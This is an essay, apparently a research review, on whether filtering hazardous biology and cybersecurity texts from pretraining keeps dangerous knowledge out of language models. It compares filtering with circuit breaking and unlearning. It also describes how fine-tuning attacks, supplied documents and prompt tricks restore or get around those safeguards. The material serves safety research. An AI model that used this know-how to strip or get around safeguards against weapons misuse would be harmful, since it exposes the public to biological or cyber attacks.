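Work on biological weapons draws on a specialised literature. Researchers often have to measure how a particular virus behaves, and a model can't simply deduce the result from general biology. The document test also suggests that this danger depends on knowledge, since the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did well once the answer was in the prompt. But the test was biased toward that conclusion, because WMDP-Bio asks for facts, and a passage containing the fact was bound to help. A planning or troubleshooting task would be a fairer test, since the model would have to combine facts over several steps.

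Laboratory work also takes practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to language models or only the internet during eight weeks of laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. This result is a poor guide to what current models can do. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a sizeable benefit, and the novices with language models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The models also dated from mid-2025.

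Keeping cells alive and free of contamination depends on the skill of the person at the bench, which neither data filtering nor reward design changes. RL could make a model a better coach, for instance one that asks the right questions about a failed experiment. But such practice needs feedback from real experiments, which are slow, or from experts, who are expensive. The model's own contribution therefore depends heavily on facts, and practice is hard to get. This makes biology a good candidate for filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues' results on factual questions support that.

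### Cyber offence

Breaking into a computer system depends much more on general programming skill. An attacker reads code, guesses where it might go wrong, writes an input to test the guess and runs it. Feedback arrives within seconds, when the program crashes, returns an error or reveals data it should protect. Many of the facts an attacker needs concern the target itself, such as its settings or source code. An agent can often read these during the attempt, and they may never have been in the corpus for a filter to remove.

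Security texts still help, and software can find them. *RedSage* (2026), which developed a model specialised in cybersecurity, trained a classifier to pick security texts out of a web corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. After mixing and the removal of near-duplicates, the dataset had about 46.8 billion tokens, roughly 0.3% of the size of the original corpus, and *RedSage* used 11.7 billion of them for training. The classifier was used to collect security texts, but a developer could use one like it to remove them.

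Removing explanations of cyberattacks from the training data would also make the model worse at writing secure code. Programmers avoid security holes by knowing how attackers exploit them. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a form, and a carelessly written program runs them. A tutorial on preventing this has to describe the attack. If a filter removes such tutorials but leaves ordinary code, the model still trains on many careless programs but not on explanations of what is wrong with them. It would probably write insecure code more often and be less able to warn its users, which would give attackers more holes to exploit.

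A finer filter might avoid some of this damage. It could keep texts about common programming mistakes but remove collections of working exploits, or techniques for bypassing the memory protections that compilers and operating systems add automatically. Most programmers would hardly notice the loss, but professionals who test and repair systems would. The model would also keep the programming skill that hacking mostly depends on.

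Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered cybersecurity texts as part of a broader experiment in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. In the main set-up, they used models with 800 million parameters. The training data had a core of about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general research papers, plus four specialised collections of about 40 million tokens each, on cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The cybersecurity collection consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. An unfiltered baseline trained on everything, while each filtered model trained on the core and at most one collection.

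The researchers measured how well each model predicted new text from each subject and expressed the result as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to predict that text equally well. For example, a filtered model with a ratio of 0.6 on cybersecurity predicts security papers as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training. The filtered models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and were trained on virology but not on the other three subjects. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on the missing subjects but stayed close to it on the core and virology.

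Incomplete filtering worked much less well. In a test with models of 400 million parameters, half the training data had no subject labels, and the filter let all of that half through. The average ratio for the subjects it was meant to remove was 0.85. The paper's own method reached 0.60 on the same data. It trains a separate module of the network for each specialised subject, which the developer can later switch off, and the modules apparently also absorbed much of what the model learned from the unlabelled texts.

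These results are only preliminary evidence about cyber offence. A model that predicts security papers poorly may still be good at finding holes in code, and all the filtered models had trained on general code. The experiment also stopped before RL, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation. They warn that no matter the method, it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from useful ones when they overlap heavily, as hacking and programming do. A more direct experiment would give filtered and unfiltered models the same RL on ordinary programming, then compare them on harmless hacking exercises. Models whose developer left cyber tasks out of RL provide evidence about designing rewards.

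### Harmful tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues instead distinguish knowledge from propensities, meaning tendencies such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. They expect that filtering can keep scientific and engineering facts out of a model, because these facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents in a corpus. A model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive, and they suspect that filtering does much less to prevent such behaviour.

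O'Brien and colleagues based this view partly on two studies from 2025, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues (not the Li of the WMDP paper). Both groups trained models on corpora without toxic or otherwise harmful text and then gave them safety training. Some of these models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, and both groups suggested that a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of Maini and colleagues' filtered model and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models did, and that a few examples in the prompt could get around their safeguards. They offer their explanation as a hypothesis, since nobody has compared facts and propensities in one controlled experiment.

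Practised skill doesn't fit neatly on either side of this contrast. A model may lack a skill, as it may lack a fact. But models learn a skill such as debugging from so many ordinary documents that deleting a small set of them would not remove it.

### Mixed hazards and better reasoning

Almost all real dangers involve both knowledge and skill, which is a serious objection to sorting them this way. Making a biological weapon takes facts, planning and laboratory skill. An attack on a computer system may require great skill and also depend on knowing one obscure detail of a protocol. The boundary also moves as models improve, because a stronger model can derive facts, such as a formula, that a weaker one may need to have read. A filter that was sufficient for one generation of models may therefore fail for the next. Automated laboratories could one day give biology the quick feedback that programmers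 already get from running code.

The distinction between knowledge and skill is best applied to the steps of a task instead of the hazard as a whole. Suppose a task has ten steps. The model succeeds 95% of the time at nine of them and 1% of the time at the other, because it lacks a fact. If errors are independent, it completes the task in about 0.6% of attempts. Perfecting the nine steps through practice raises this only to 1%, whereas supplying the fact raises it to 60% if the model then succeeds at the tenth step 95% of the time too. A developer therefore only needs to find one necessary step that depends on a fact the model can't derive, and keep that fact out. This doesn't require deciding whether biological weapons are mainly a matter of knowledge.

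Some facts can't be deduced, however well a model reasons. A vase's catalogue number, for example, can't be worked out from the vase itself. Many measured properties of living things can be only partly deduced, because they depend on accidents of evolution. As models reason better, fewer facts are worth filtering out, but some still are.

This defence of filtering works only if there is no way around the blocked step and the user can't supply the missing fact. In cyber offence, both conditions often fail, since a system tends to have more than one weakness and an agent can inspect it for the details. They are more likely to hold in biology, where an alternative method may require its own specialised knowledge and a novice may not know which fact is missing. Even there, a developer has to repeat the tests with documents, sampling and practice for each new model, because a stronger model may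 work out facts that its predecessor had to read.

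## How well does removing biology texts from pretraining work?

The most detailed public test of filtering in biology is *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, with and without texts related to biological weapons, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reported a similar experiment the same month. In both studies, filtering lowered scores on hazardous topics and hardly changed scores on other subjects. The drop was about 13 percentage points in *Deep Ignorance* and 3 in the Anthropic study, mostly because Anthropic's unfiltered model had much less hazardous knowledge to begin with.

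### A filter in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues took about 410 million documents from DCLM, a large collection of English web pages. Running a language model over all of them would take a lot of compute, so their filter first does a simple word search, then runs a language model only on the documents the search picks out.

The search uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the 24,453 research papers that WMDP's creators had collected on the subjects of its biology questions. The model also checked whether each term related to biological risk. They then counted each term's occurrences in these papers and in papers on general biology, and kept the term only if at least 40% were in the first group. The list includes specific terms such as "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs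 to, and broad ones such as "bioinformatics". A document stays in the corpus if it contains fewer than two of the terms, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did.

A classifier then examines the remaining 8%. It is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that sorts texts into categories instead of continuing them. The researchers trained it on 198,184 examples, many of them research papers. Because the same knowledge can also appear in lecture notes or exam questions, they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added labelled web pages. The classifier estimates how likely each passage is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter removes the whole document if any passage scores above 0.0105, or about 1%. This threshold is very cautious. At a threshold of 0.5, the same filter removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents.

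Filtering added little to the cost of training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as

*C = 8.32 · P · D*

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and 8.32 is a factor they measured on their own machines. For 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, this gives 3.14 × 10²² operations. Building the two-stage filter and running it on the whole corpus took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% as many. About two thirds of that went into having Llama write and label examples for the classifier, which a developer needs to do only once. The cost of the filter also doesn't depend on the size of the model. For a model with ten times as many parameters and the same corpus, it would fall to about 0.08%.

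O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the blocklist catches. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining corpus the same way but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The researchers replaced these with documents that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had approved, which were mostly harmless science. Otherwise, the model would have trained on less science overall, which might have lowered its scores.

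Both filters removed a lot of harmless text. In a test on labelled research papers, the blocklist caught 98% of the papers it was meant to catch, but these made up only 58% of all the papers it flagged. That share fell to 44% when the researchers added web pages to the test. The classifier also made mistakes. The weak filter removed from midtraining a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that ended early because of Covid, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. It also removed useful medical texts, including a review of the causes of Crohn's disease and an article on combining antibiotics.

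It is less clear how much the filters missed. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure this on the real corpus, because doing so would have required labeling many documents by hand. They infer from the models' low scores that the filters caught enough. That is reasonable for the facts in the test, but the scores are little evidence about hazardous facts that the test leaves out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that removing single tokens instead of whole documents may waste less text.

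### What the filtered models still knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining with a larger share of academic papers and instructions. The filtered models trained on a small part of their data twice so that all models processed the same amount of text. Each run took about five days on 128 GPUs. All other settings were identical, so score differences should come from the data.

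On the full WMDP-Bio test, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the weakly filtered model 41.2% and the strongly filtered one 39.9%. Both filtered models thus did worse than the 46% that always choosing the longest answer would get, so the versions of the test that resist such tricks are more informative. The table also includes a model for which they used both stages of the filter throughout. All scores are in per cent:

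| Filter | WMDP-Bio without guessable questions | WMDP-Bio with answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Two stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Filtering lowered the models' accuracy to about chance (25%) when they had to rate each answer separately, but they stayed about ten points above chance when they could compare the options. Some of those ten points may come from guessing tricks that the researchers failed to screen out. Partial knowledge may also contribute, since a model with a rough idea of virology can rule out an absurd answer without knowing the right one.

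Rating answers separately is also a harder test. Even the unfiltered model scored only 36.3%, about 11 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and a model could drop to 25% while still knowing something. The fall to chance is good evidence that filtering removed much of the knowledge, but it doesn't show that filtering removed all of it.

A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice questions, leaving the model less familiar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on another 98,764 documents containing multiple-choice questions, after filtering those documents with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore explains little or none of the gap.

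Besides MMLU, the general tests cover everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag). The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The average across the general tests rose with the weak filter, but nearly all of the rise came from LAMBADA. The paper gives two different LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model, 47.1% and 51.9%, so much of the apparent improvement may be noise.

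These averages could hide losses in medicine, since they include few questions on subjects like hepatitis or antibiotic resistance. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may change a model in ways standard tests don't detect. Still, they were surprised by how little the filters hurt performance, and came to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. Using both stages throughout worked nearly as well as the strong filter, which suggests that a developer could keep many of the documents the blocklist catches.

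### Suppressing knowledge after training

Filtering has to compete with cheaper methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, which earlier work had found to be the best at resisting tampering. Circuit breaking works on activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while a model processes text. The developer adds small trainable parts, called adapters, to several layers and trains them on two sets of texts. On harmless texts, the adapters should leave the activations as they were. On hazardous texts, they should turn the original activations *h* into new ones *h′* at right angles to them, so that

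*h · h′ = 0*

This is meant to scramble the model's processing of hazardous subjects and leave everything else intact.

The other comparison method combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. At every training step, an optimiser searches for small changes to the model's activations that would bring out the unwanted answer. Training then makes the model less likely to give that answer even with those changes. This trains the model against an attacker who can change its activations.

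Before any retraining, these methods and filtering were about equally good. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more, while filtering did slightly better when the models rated each answer separately. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt began with 16 solved questions, and filtering did better on average when the prompt began with a string of characters that an optimiser had chosen to bring out correct answers. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking were the hardest to attack through prompts.

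Based on these results, a developer would have little reason to choose filtering over circuit breaking if users could reach the model only through the developer's interface. The developer can apply circuit breaking to an existing model, whereas a new filter requires a new pretraining run.

### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

The two methods differed much more once an attacker could retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the papers that the WMDP creators collected, including the sources of many of the test questions. They made two passes through the papers, totaling about 305 million tokens and 10,000 training steps. Each model went through four such attacks, two that adjusted all its parameters and two that trained only small adapters.

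The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that the scores of the models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little training. They conclude that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining. Most earlier studies of fine-tuning attacks had stopped at 1,500 steps or fewer.

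O'Brien and colleagues got an even clearer result when they repeated the attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although nothing in the new training was aimed at biological weapons, so the knowledge must have been in the model all along. The filtered models did not improve at all, as one would expect if they had never learned it. Honest users often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so they could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without noticing.

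Other methods share circuit breaking's weakness. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods for making a model forget the same biology, and none prevented the model from relearning it once the attackers had tried enough learning rates.

Filtering protected better than the alternatives, but the protection is still modest. One attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which is roughly 0.2% of the 15,600 or so GPU-hours used to pretrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not very much, and that someone who can run a hundred can almost certainly run several thousand more. So they claim only that filtering resists tampering, and don't expect it to hold against unlimited training on good data.

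The researchers hope that attackers will struggle to find suitable texts. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly hazardous material would require rarer expertise. This argument is only partly convincing, because the papers used in the attack were already published biomedical research, and software can do much of the searching. However, the researchers made the attack easier by using papers that closely matched the test, and someone trying to build a real weapon would have no such collection to start from.

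Researchers also haven't settled how much of filtering's advantage comes from missing information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) later tested the same models and found that the advantage can disappear or even reverse in some short attacks. Other researchers now treat filtering as the baseline to improve on. *DETER* (2026), for example, tests whether developers can make a model harder to retrain by using the texts that a filter would discard.

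### When the prompt contains the answer

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models can use hazardous information from the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. In the closed-book version, the prompt contained only the question, and in the open-book version it also contained the abstract. The filtered models scored near chance on the closed-book version but came close to the unfiltered model on the open-book version.

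Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models do much worse on the open-book questions, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking. When the researchers fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both, so the combination of filtering and circuit breaking is weakest for open-weight models, where developers most need it.

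The paper plays this weakness down in a footnote, arguing that a user who can supply the right document could read it themselves and gains little from the model. That may hold for questions about a single abstract, but it is much less convincing for a model that can combine many papers and plan the next step. O'Brien (2026), the study's lead author, has since changed his mind. He writes that he was thinking too much of the chatbots of summer 2025, and that AI agents now help him a great deal with running experiments, even though he can program the experiments himself. He worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and he considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models.

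For a closed-weight model, the same property can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive biology in a separate database and give the filtered model access to it only when serving trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The developer could later withdraw a user's access.

### Training on false documents

Besides filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the model false information, since fine-tuning might take longer if an attacker first had to overwrite it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One version replaced names and numbers with false ones that a layperson would find plausible. The other, much cruder version replaced the sensitive content with jumbled school-level cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the midtraining data of strongly filtered models.

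Training the models on false biology documents didn't work. The models relearned the biology slightly more slowly on the multiple-choice test, but on the other measures the false documents raised scores more often than they lowered them. This is odd, since a false document can't teach a true fact. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to pick up on hints in the questions. They also point out that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the false claims probably didn't form a coherent picture that a model could learn. An earlier demonstration by Anthropic had changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, so a more careful attempt may still work.

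If documents full of errors can raise a model's score on WMDP-Bio, a small rise after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned anything dangerous.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues filtered for a wider range of subjects, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six ways of scoring documents, from searching for hazardous names to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether a text broke a written set of rules. They compared the methods on harmful and harmless documents written by Claude, using the F1 score. This combines the share of flagged documents that are really harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and a perfect method scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

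The ranking poorly predicted how well the filters would work in pretraining. When Chen and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check after the small model, the filter did not reduce harmful knowledge, and the model scored slightly higher on it than without filtering. The small model alone worked better. The researchers think real web documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones they used for the comparison. A classifier's results on test documents are therefore not enough to show that the filter works.

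For the main result, Chen and colleagues compared a filtered and an unfiltered model that had trained on the same number of documents. They describe both only as medium-sized. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which the researchers report as a reduction of 33%. The number is correct, but it refers to the part of the score above chance:

*(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67*

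The filtered model lost about a third of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, which is less than 9% of the unfiltered model's whole score. Subtracting chance makes sense because no filter can remove points that come from blind guessing, but it leaves small numbers, which makes the percentage uncertain. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points for each score. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

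At the chosen setting, the filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code or prose. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some settings and falling at others. When the team made the filter more aggressive, scores on harmless chemistry and biology fell first, so the team watched those most closely. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

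### Why the two results look so different

Subtracting chance in both studies brings them much closer together:

| Study and filter | Unfiltered | Filtered | Points lost | Share of the lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 | 46% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, weak filter | 52.8% | 41.2% | 11.6 | 42% |
| Anthropic | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |

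A simple model of guessing makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its expected score *s* is then

*s = k + (1 − k)/4*, so *k = (s − 0.25)/0.75*

By this estimate, the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* answered 37% of the questions correctly without guessing, and the strongly filtered one 20%. Anthropic's unfiltered model did so for about 12%, and its filtered one for about 8%, so there was less knowledge for filtering to remove. If Anthropic's unfiltered model had scored 52.8% and filtering had removed the same third of its lead over chance, the score would have fallen by about 9 points instead of 3.

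The remaining difference probably comes from how the teams built their filters. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Chen and colleagues at Anthropic chose a setting that left useful abilities intact. O'Brien and colleagues also derived their blocklist from papers that included the sources of the WMDP-Bio questions, so their filter was especially likely to remove the facts in the test and might work less well on hazardous facts from other papers. Anthropic's filter also covered more kinds of weapons. Because Anthropic published neither the size of its models nor the share of documents it removed, readers can't work out how much each factor contributed.

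Guessing tricks also affect this comparison, because the calculation assumes that a model with no biology knowledge scores 25%. A model that tends to choose longer answers will score higher even without that knowledge, and filtering biology texts won't change this tendency. If such tricks account for part of the scores above chance in both studies, the filters removed a larger share of the actual knowledge than the table suggests.

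### What a multiple-choice score leaves open

The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* was weak even for its time. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio to save the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of about the same size, scored 72.4%, and larger open-weight models scored 78% to 86% in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). A stronger model might learn more from each document, including those a filter misses, and experiments with a weak model can't rule that out.

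The filtered models were also not trained with RL or separately trained to follow instructions, so the experiments show how filtering affects a base model. They did not test whether RL on ordinary scientific tasks would help a model make better use of the biology that remained, or whether an attacker could use RL to restore what was missing.

WMDP-Bio also doesn't test planning or troubleshooting, so a model can score low and still be dangerous if it reasons well about documents it is given, as the open-book results suggest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes a developer's results for its own model on the chemistry part of WMDP, likewise cautions that differences in such scores don't directly establish differences in the ability to help with misuse.

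Finally, an average score doesn't show which facts a model has lost. Two models could both score 40%, but one could be much more dangerous if only it still knows a fact that an attacker needs. To find out, experts would have to identify such facts and test for them separately. They would also have to keep the questions secret, because a published list would help attackers.

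## Does filtering still work in larger models and in models of biological sequences?

All the models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Both are plausible. A larger model learns more from each document, including the ones a filter misses. But it also learns more specialised knowledge from an unfiltered corpus, so filtering takes more away from it.

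In experiments that tested several model sizes, filtering has so far been more effective in larger models, at least relative to unfiltered models of the same size. This is true of both text and protein models. However, in the protein experiments, fine-tuning restored nearly all of the performance lost to filtering for less than $80.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document on a harmless subject may contain a sentence or two on a hazardous one. A document filter has to remove the whole document or leave those sentences in, and models can learn from such fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents with a few scattered French phrases, and researchers could still get some basic French out of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous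 subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

To label tokens, the researchers ran documents through Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its internal state into features. Claude models described each feature and sorted the descriptions, which left about 600 medical features. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features activate four standard deviations above average on it. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one medical feature, so it covers all of "insert the catheter", not just the last word.

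Labelling an entire corpus this way would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It uses the text on both sides of each token, because only the context shows whether "virus" means a disease or a computer program. On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 against the autoencoder's labels.

They then compared two ways of filtering the medical tokens. Suppose a news report contains the sentence "The flood spread cholera before help arrived". With loss masking, "cholera" stays in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict it. The sentence remains coherent, though the model can still learn something about the word from its surroundings. With removal, a placeholder replaces "cholera", so the model never processes the word but trains on a sentence with a missing word. Both methods keep the rest of the report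 in the training data.

Rathi and Radford tested whether token filtering spares useful text by training models with 521 million parameters and filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. For the same increase in loss on medical papers, token filtering raised the loss on biology papers less than document filtering did.

They also trained their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, to answer questions. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. For open-ended health questions, the paper reports a tenfold drop in correct answers in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another. One answer listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

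Token filtering didn't make refusals harder to train, either. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests any more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtering result differs from those of the studies of toxic text, in which some filtered models were easier to jailbreak. Rathi and Radford suggest that their models only had to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, whereas toxic text consists of familiar words used in an abusive way.

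### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford measure a filter's effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. If a filtered model takes 1,000 GPU-hours to train, and an unfiltered model would predict medical text as well after 100, the slowdown is 10.

For the largest models, the slowdown on medicine was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size, starting from models with 61 million parameters.

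The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than it looks because it seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the data. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The largest training run therefore used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest run's compute would be smaller than any in the series.

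Large slowdowns can also come from moderate differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. Over a limited range, the loss of an unfiltered model roughly follows

*L = a · C^(−b)*

where *C* is compute and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* were 0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss about 56% higher. That is a big difference for a language model, but it doesn't mean that the model knows 7,000 times less medicine.

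### The trend up to 5 billion parameters

In Roland and colleagues' study of removable modules, filtered models also fell further behind as they grew, across seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The smallest model trained on about a billion tokens and the largest on about 100 billion, with the specialised subjects at 1% of the general data throughout. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject and can't be learned from other text.

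Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from a missing subject also restored less of the lost capability in larger models. But the researchers used the same amount of text for every model size, so larger models got less of it relative to their original training data. They also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so chance could have affected the results at those sizes.

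All these comparisons are with an unfiltered model of the same size. In their shorter account of the work, Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller filtered ones. The formula for loss shows how both can be true. Suppose the filtered models' loss falls more slowly, as *a′ · C^(−c)* with *c* smaller than *b*. Such a model is as good at the missing subject as an unfiltered model with compute *E*, where

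*E ∝ C^(c/b)* and slowdown *= C/E ∝ C^(1 − c/b)*

If *c* is half of *b*, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. The compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model on the missing subject also grows tenfold. A filter can therefore look more effective with each generation of models while the filtered models become more dangerous. Developers who worry about a particular level of danger have to measure it directly, because they can't infer from the slowdown whether a model has reached it.

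The models in these experiments are also far smaller than the largest ones. Frontier companies rarely publish the size of their models, but even the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took several hundred times as much compute as Roland and colleagues' largest model and a few thousand times as much as Rathi and Radford's, estimated from parameters times tokens. *Deep Ignorance* used more compute than either, but tested only one model size.

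The trend could reverse somewhere in that gap. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a few it finds with a search tool. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious documents in a corpus, gives this concern some support. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the number of such documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of the documents a filter misses, larger models need more accurate filters.

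### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Labelling errors already matter in small models. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Removing more tokens can make up for a poor classifier, especially in larger models, but it also worsens performance on everything else.

Another approach keeps the hazardous texts in the corpus and controls where the model stores what it learns from them. Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject, such as biology. The whole network predicts the tokens of texts labeled "biology", but training on these texts changes only the reserved parameters. For some of the texts labeled harmless, the researchers switch the reserved parameters off, so the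 rest of the network learns to work without them. All other texts train the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

This method still works when some labels are missing because the reserved parameters come to specialise in biology. Unlabelled biology texts then mostly change these parameters too, although nothing forces them to. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly different texts would change each part of a trained network.

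Experiments with the method used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With an ordinary filter, the model would have learned from all of it. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny.

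A more realistic test used Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens, and articles on medicine or chemistry contained more biology but weren't labeled as biology. At any given level of general performance, gradient masking removed more biology knowledge from the model than either of two filters, one that deleted only biology articles and one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. However, with gradient masking the model needed about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance (the paper gives both figures).

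Gradient masking was no harder to undo than filtering. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filter for biology articles only | 85 million |
| Filter for biology and related subjects | 92 million |
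| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original corpus contained only about 137 million tokens of biology articles, so recovery took around two thirds that much text. In models this small, relearning a subject takes almost as much training as learning it the first time.

Roland and colleagues use modules to extend the same idea to several subjects at once. In their main experiment, a cybersecurity text always trains the cybersecurity module and trains the shared network about half the time. Training the shared network on such texts more often improves general performance but also spreads the hazardous knowledge. In a test on children's stories, always training the shared network on texts about the removed topics, rather than never, raised the compute ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 on the removed topics.

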